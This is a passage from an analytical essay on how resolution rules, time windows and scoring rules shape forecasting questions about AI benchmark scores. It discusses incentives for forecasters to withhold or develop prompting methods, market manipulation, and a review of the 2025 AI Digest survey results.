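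The formula assumes that the rate never changes, that people publish a method's score as soon as they find the method, and that the model stays available. Because P(T) approaches 100% as T grows, the formula also assumes that some method would eventually reach the threshold. That is doubtful for a high threshold, since faulty questions can cap the score. The constant rate is doubtful too, because people lose interest in old models. The table adds a version in which the rate halves every year, and another in which the rate is constant but there is a 40% chance that no method will ever reach the threshold.

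| Assumption | At release | 1 year | 3 years | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 20% | 51% | 82% | 100% |
| Rate halves every year | 20% | 44% | 57% | 61% |
| Constant rate, 40% chance that nothing works | 20% | 36% | 51% | 60% |

In all three versions, the window matters a lot in the first year. After that, the versions differ so much that a question with no time limit is mostly a bet on which one is right.

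### Track records

The window also affects how hard a question is. Someone who knows the true probability q and states it still loses q(1 − q) on average. Under the constant-rate model, this average loss is 0.16 for a question about the release score, 0.25 for one with a one-year window and 0.15 for one with a three-year window. Two equally good forecasters can therefore have quite different average losses if only one of them answered questions with a one-year window.

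Forecasters who care about their average score can improve it by skipping uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) makes it worse, in expectation, by answering any question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. Someone who averages 0.16 should therefore skip everything between 20% and 80%, even when they know the exact probability. That range includes most questions on which a later method might plausibly change the answer, which are the ones on which an organiser most needs advice. Comparing each forecaster with the crowd on the same question helps, but Sempere and Lawsen show that averaging these relative scores still gives people reasons to skip questions.

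A single reversal can matter in a short record. If A and B have each answered 20 questions, changing the MMLU question's resolution from no to yes raises A's average loss by 0.03 and lowers B's by 0.02. When Bosse and colleagues had AI models forecast the questions that their system wrote, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134 and GPT-5 averaged 0.149, a gap half the size of the change in A's average.

Their automatic resolver also got about 5% of its answers wrong. Some of these errors turn a yes into a no and others turn a no into a yes, so they partly cancel over 1,499 questions, which limits the damage. Reversals caused by later prompting don't cancel on questions about passing a threshold, so they keep helping the same forecasters however many questions there are.

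### Who does better under which rule

The rules differ in how much they reward three kinds of knowledge that help with benchmark questions: knowing that a model can do more than its published score suggests, knowing how slowly people run and publish tests, and knowing the scaffold.

| Rule | Foreseeing hidden ability | Foreseeing slow publication | Knowing the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline score | Pays if somebody shows the ability in time | Pays well | Helps with predicting developers' own scores |
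| Best-elicited score | Pays well, perhaps after years | Worth little | Worth little, because any scaffold may win |
| Fixed-protocol score | Pays only if the protocol brings the ability out | Matters if the tester is slow | Pays well |
| Best score within limits | Pays if the method is cheap enough and early enough | Worth less if late tests count | Helps, especially with its running cost |

In the earlier example, there is a 90% chance of a capable system but only a 63% chance of a published score. Under the deadline rule, a forecaster who forgets about publication and says 90% loses an extra 0.27², or 0.073, on average. If the window is long enough to make publication certain, 90% becomes the right answer and a forecaster who says 63% loses the same extra amount, so cautious forecasts aren't safer in general.

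Under a fixed protocol, a forecaster who used OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini on FrontierMath to predict Epoch AI's measurement would have been about 20 points too high.

Inside knowledge gives employees of AI companies the largest advantage under the deadline rule. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* relays a February 2026 Wired report that OpenAI had fired an employee for allegedly using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Employees of AI companies have a smaller advantage under the best-elicited rule, because Microsoft, Greenblatt and Poetiq found several of the largest late gains using models that somebody else had built. That rule favors whoever has just found a way to raise a model's score and hasn't told anybody.

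A forecaster who knows a better prompt often has a reason to keep it private for a while. Sempere and Lawsen point out that tournaments rewarding accuracy relative to other people discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. They suspect this is why most forecasts on the platform Good Judgment Open have blank comments. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* studies a small version of the problem, in which Alice forecasts, then Bob, then Alice again, and a proper rule scores every forecast. Alice will tell the truth the second time, when no one forecasts after her, but the first time she may do better by lying or keeping silent. If she has a prompt that adds ten points to an old model's score, the crowd's forecast may be too low until her last turn.

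### Working to change the answer

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that the theory of honest forecasting, which goes back to Brier in 1950, largely assumes that making a prediction doesn't affect the outcome. On a best-elicited question, anyone with access to the model can affect the outcome by finding a better prompt.

The incentive is easiest to calculate in a prediction market, where a yes-share pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise. A trader who holds N yes-shares and can raise the probability of a yes from p to p′ gains N(p′ − p) on average. With 1,000 shares and a method that would raise the probability from 30% to 80%, the average gain is $500. If the time and computing cost more than $500, a trader who cares only about money won't do the work.

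The sums traded on most benchmark questions are too small to pay for new prompting work. Greenblatt's run on the unpublished ARC puzzles cost $40,000, and a trader would need 80,000 shares to earn that back from a rise of 50 points. The market shown in Struct's *Will the next Google Gemini model added to the Arena leaderboard debut* had drawn about $2,000 of trading from 20 people. Greenblatt and Microsoft apparently did their work without a bet to fund it.

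A trader can do better by finding the method before buying the shares. At a price of 30 cents, each share bought before the announcement earns 70 cents. The trader's profit is limited by how many shares other people will sell at that price.

The size of the gain also depends on how uncertain the question is. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model traders inside a company who bet on whether a project will finish on time and can also help or hinder it. Each trader's effort shifts the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), by an amount m. With natural logarithms, m = 1 raises a 50% chance to 73% but a 5% chance only to 12.5%, so the same effort adds about three times as many percentage points when the chance starts at 50%.

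In their model, optimists hold shares that pay on success and try to make success more likely, while pessimists try to make it less likely. Some of this effort is wasted because it cancels out, but it usually doesn't cancel completely, so opening a market changes the chance of the event it was supposed to predict.

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that pushing an outcome down is as hard as pushing it up. When a question settles on the best score anyone has elicited, pushing down is harder. Someone who bets on no can't undo a prompt that another person has published, and can only argue that it shouldn't count or hold back a method of their own. Bettors' efforts to influence the score should therefore push it up on balance.

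### Keeping a method private

A trader who holds N no-shares and has found such a method avoids a loss of N(p′ − p) by keeping it secret. If the trader has 1,000 shares, the question has a year left and other people find methods at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance that nobody else finds one is e^(−0.5), or 61%. The shares then have an expected value of about $610 if the trader stays silent, and would be worth nothing if the trader published a method that settles the question.

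But if the market is busy and the price reflects the same 61%, the trader would do better to sell the no-shares for about $610, buy yes-shares at 39 cents and then publish. Silence is the best choice mainly for people who can't change sides, either because the market has too few buyers or because the contest has locked their forecasts. AI Digest's 2025 survey locked its forecasts in January, so for eleven months a respondent with low forecasts could have gained by withholding a high score, though there is no sign that anyone did this.

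*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies how to pay forecasters without giving them a reason to do harm. For example, a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage an attack, and a company's internal market on a product launch may encourage sabotage. The paper calls a payment scheme "principal-aligned" if it never rewards actions that the organiser would not want.

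An organiser who wants to know what a model can do doesn't want forecasters to hide a prompting method. One remedy is to pay every forecaster a bonus b whenever the answer is yes, on top of the usual score. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty still gives the best expected result. A forecaster who stated probability p gets b − (1 − p)² from a yes and −p² from a no. The difference is b + 2p − 1, so if b is at least 1, the largest possible Brier loss, no forecaster gets more from a no than from a yes.

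The bonus is expensive because the organiser doesn't know who might be hiding something, so in a survey of 421 people it has to promise the bonus to all 421. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, with n forecasters, a principal-aligned scheme can cost on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one in the worst case. The bonus also has no effect when prizes depend on rank, because paying it to everyone doesn't change the ranking.

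The reverse case, a forecaster who works hard to make a yes come true, may need no remedy. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) describes working to speed up a software release as a desirable way to influence a forecast's outcome. Finding a better prompt looks much the same. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights would like somebody to find the model's hidden abilities beforehand, and a market that pays forecasters to do so gives the company both a forecast and a demonstration.

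This reply is convincing for a planner but weaker for somebody measuring the pace of AI. If the market's own money paid for the discovery, two equally capable models could end up with different best-elicited scores because traders had bet more on one of them. The argument also assumes that the winning method brings out a real ability, but a yes-holder gets paid just as much for a scaffold that exploits a flaw in the test.

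### Cheaper ways to move a result

Under the deadline rule, whoever sets the date of a press release can control the outcome without doing any research. Minerva's MATH score, for example, made the deadline by a single day, though nothing suggests that anyone chose the date with a bet in mind.

Traders can profit from moving a price just before it settles a contract, if moving it is cheap and the stakes are high. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays out if Bitcoin rises over five minutes. After the contract launched, net order flow on the largest Bitcoin exchange jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each settlement, and the price partly moved back within seconds. In the cycles that Dai, Jia and Yu classify as manipulated, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in two months. The accounts were identified by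 their profits, so the figure doesn't prove anyone's intent.

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the last 60 seconds. A group of accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. The fifteen-minute version of the contract had shown little manipulation even before the change.

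The lesson about averaging applies to benchmarks, but the one about longer horizons does not. A longer horizon helps with Bitcoin because ordinary trading outweighs an attempt to push the price, whereas a longer window on a best score gives people more time to raise it permanently. If a question settled on the average of the record at six month-ends, delaying an announcement past one of them would remove only a sixth of its effect on the average.

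Some AI rankings are easier to move than a benchmark score. The Gemini market settles on Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found in an offline simulation that an attacker could change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes if the site had no defences against bots. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found such rankings vulnerable to three kinds of attack, but used a smaller dataset than the full leaderboard. Unlike a trader who finds a better prompt, one who buys votes produces no information about the model.

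False claims are another risk. Sempere and Lawsen describe a dubious 2017 poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The poll could only move the price, because the election settled the bet, but a fake benchmark score could settle the question. This is a good reason for Steinhardt's requirement that a claim be credible and come from a paper or a company.

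Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. If a well-known forecaster gives an old model almost no chance of solving a puzzle, few people may try to get it to succeed. Suppose the true chance is 20% when the forecast is 0%, and rises by 5 percentage points for every 10 points added to the forecast. A forecast of 40% would then be accurate, because publishing it makes the true chance 40%. Its expected Brier loss is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. With a forecast of 0%, the true chance is 20% and the expected loss is 0.20. The scoring rule rewards the inaccurate forecast because it makes the outcome more predictable.

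*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves that proper scoring rules can fail in this way and suggests auditing forecasters and penalising those who fail. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that an organiser can choose a rule for yes-or-no questions that makes the best-scoring forecast almost accurate, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. No rule can guarantee this with more than two outcomes, which counts against asking for a benchmark score as a number. The problem shrinks quickly as the forecaster's influence falls, and one respondent among hundreds can ignore it. If the true chance rose by only 1 percentage point for every 10-point rise in the forecast, and 40% were again the accurate forecast, a forecast of about 39% would get the best expected Brier score.

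### Did forecasters underestimate AI progress?

People often say that forecasters have underestimated AI. AI Digest's survey for 2025 is a good test because it covered five benchmarks at once. These are its median forecasts and the scores on which the questions settled, as Epoch AI reports them:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
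| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |

The large misses on Cybench and OSWorld don't depend on counting later methods, which would only have made them larger. Even OSWorld's first, uncorrected result was above the forecast. The rule does change the verdict on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, where the forecasts look almost perfect against the published scores but would have looked too cautious after one late improvement. The 0.7-point difference on FrontierMath is also well within the noise, since a score of 40% on about 300 problems has a standard error of almost 3 points.

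SWE-bench Verified is the exception, and it would have been hard to reverse. Even counting every task that at least one of Epoch AI's models had solved gives only 87%, which is below the forecast. The 85% that *AI 2027* forecast for the middle of that year was also higher than every published figure.

The 2022 miss on MATH is less conclusive than it looks, because Minerva only just made the deadline. A one-month grace period would have made the verdict less arbitrary, because Minerva's result would have counted even if Google had published it a day later.

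Re-scoring old forecasts of the published record under a more generous rule would wrongly suggest that people had underestimated AI even more. It adds the (r − q)² penalty for misreading the question, although the forecasters read it correctly, and the error always makes their forecasts look too low.

Other parts of the survey don't involve elicitation. Respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Some may have misunderstood "annualised" or started from an outdated figure, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains most of the gap. Respondents also overestimated how many Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%. The evidence suggests that they underestimated some things by a lot regardless of the resolution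 rule, but that on the closest benchmark questions, the direction of their error depends on the rule.

### Asking about both numbers

The most direct remedy is to ask two questions. One settles on the best score published by the deadline, and the other on the best score published up to, say, two years later. A forecaster with the beliefs that A and B might share would answer 20% and 70%, and nobody would have to guess which number the organiser meant. The 50-point difference is the probability that a new method will turn a no into a yes. The organiser can also check the answers for consistency, since the second probability should never be lower than the first.

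Paired questions take more time to run. The expert who checked answers for Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help, so adding a second question to each of 50 would take about 11 more hours. The two answers are also closely related, so a forecaster who misjudges the model will usually score badly on both. An organiser who averages scores should therefore count the pair as one question.

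Alternatively, forecasters can predict the gap between the two scores. This separates people who misjudged the model from people who misjudged how much later prompting would raise its score. For example, GPT-4's later MMLU score was 8.1 points above Steinhardt's median, and 3.7 of those points came after the question had closed.

Asking for the gap as a single number works poorly because the likely outcomes are so far apart. If there is a 60% chance of no gain and a 40% chance of a 25-point gain, a contest that scores by absolute error rewards a forecast of zero, which hides the possibility of a large gain. One that scores by squared error rewards a forecast of 10 points, a gain that won't happen. Asking for the probability of a gain of at least 5 points, and of at least 20, works better. The gap also depends on how hard the developer tried at first. A careless first score leaves more room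 for improvement, so an employee who had bet on a large gap would have a reason to be careless.

A fixed window after release is simpler, since it needs only one question. The Gemini market is an extreme case, because it settles on the score at noon on the day after the model first appears on the leaderboard. Forecasters get their results almost at once, but any ability revealed by later prompting doesn't affect their payout. A one-year window would include most of the known late gains and give every model the same amount of time, which would remove the advantage that older models have under a calendar deadline. However, a question about models released up to December 2027 couldn't settle until December 2028.

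Annulling the question when a late method divides people spares both A and B a loss, but it also changes the best forecast. Under the same beliefs as before, the model has a 20% chance of passing at release, a 50% chance of passing only with a later method, and a 30% chance of never passing. If forecasters know the organiser will annul the question in the second case, only the other two cases affect their scores. The best forecast is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40%, which matches neither the 20% chance of passing at release nor the 70% chance of ever passing. Anyone who correctly foresaw a later method gets no points for it.

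These distortions arise only if forecasters can expect annulment to be more likely under some answers than others. AI Digest's survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, and the question closed without an answer. Few respondents could have predicted this, so it gave them little reason to distort their forecasts. But forecasters can anticipate the discovery of a better prompt, and some of them can bring it about.
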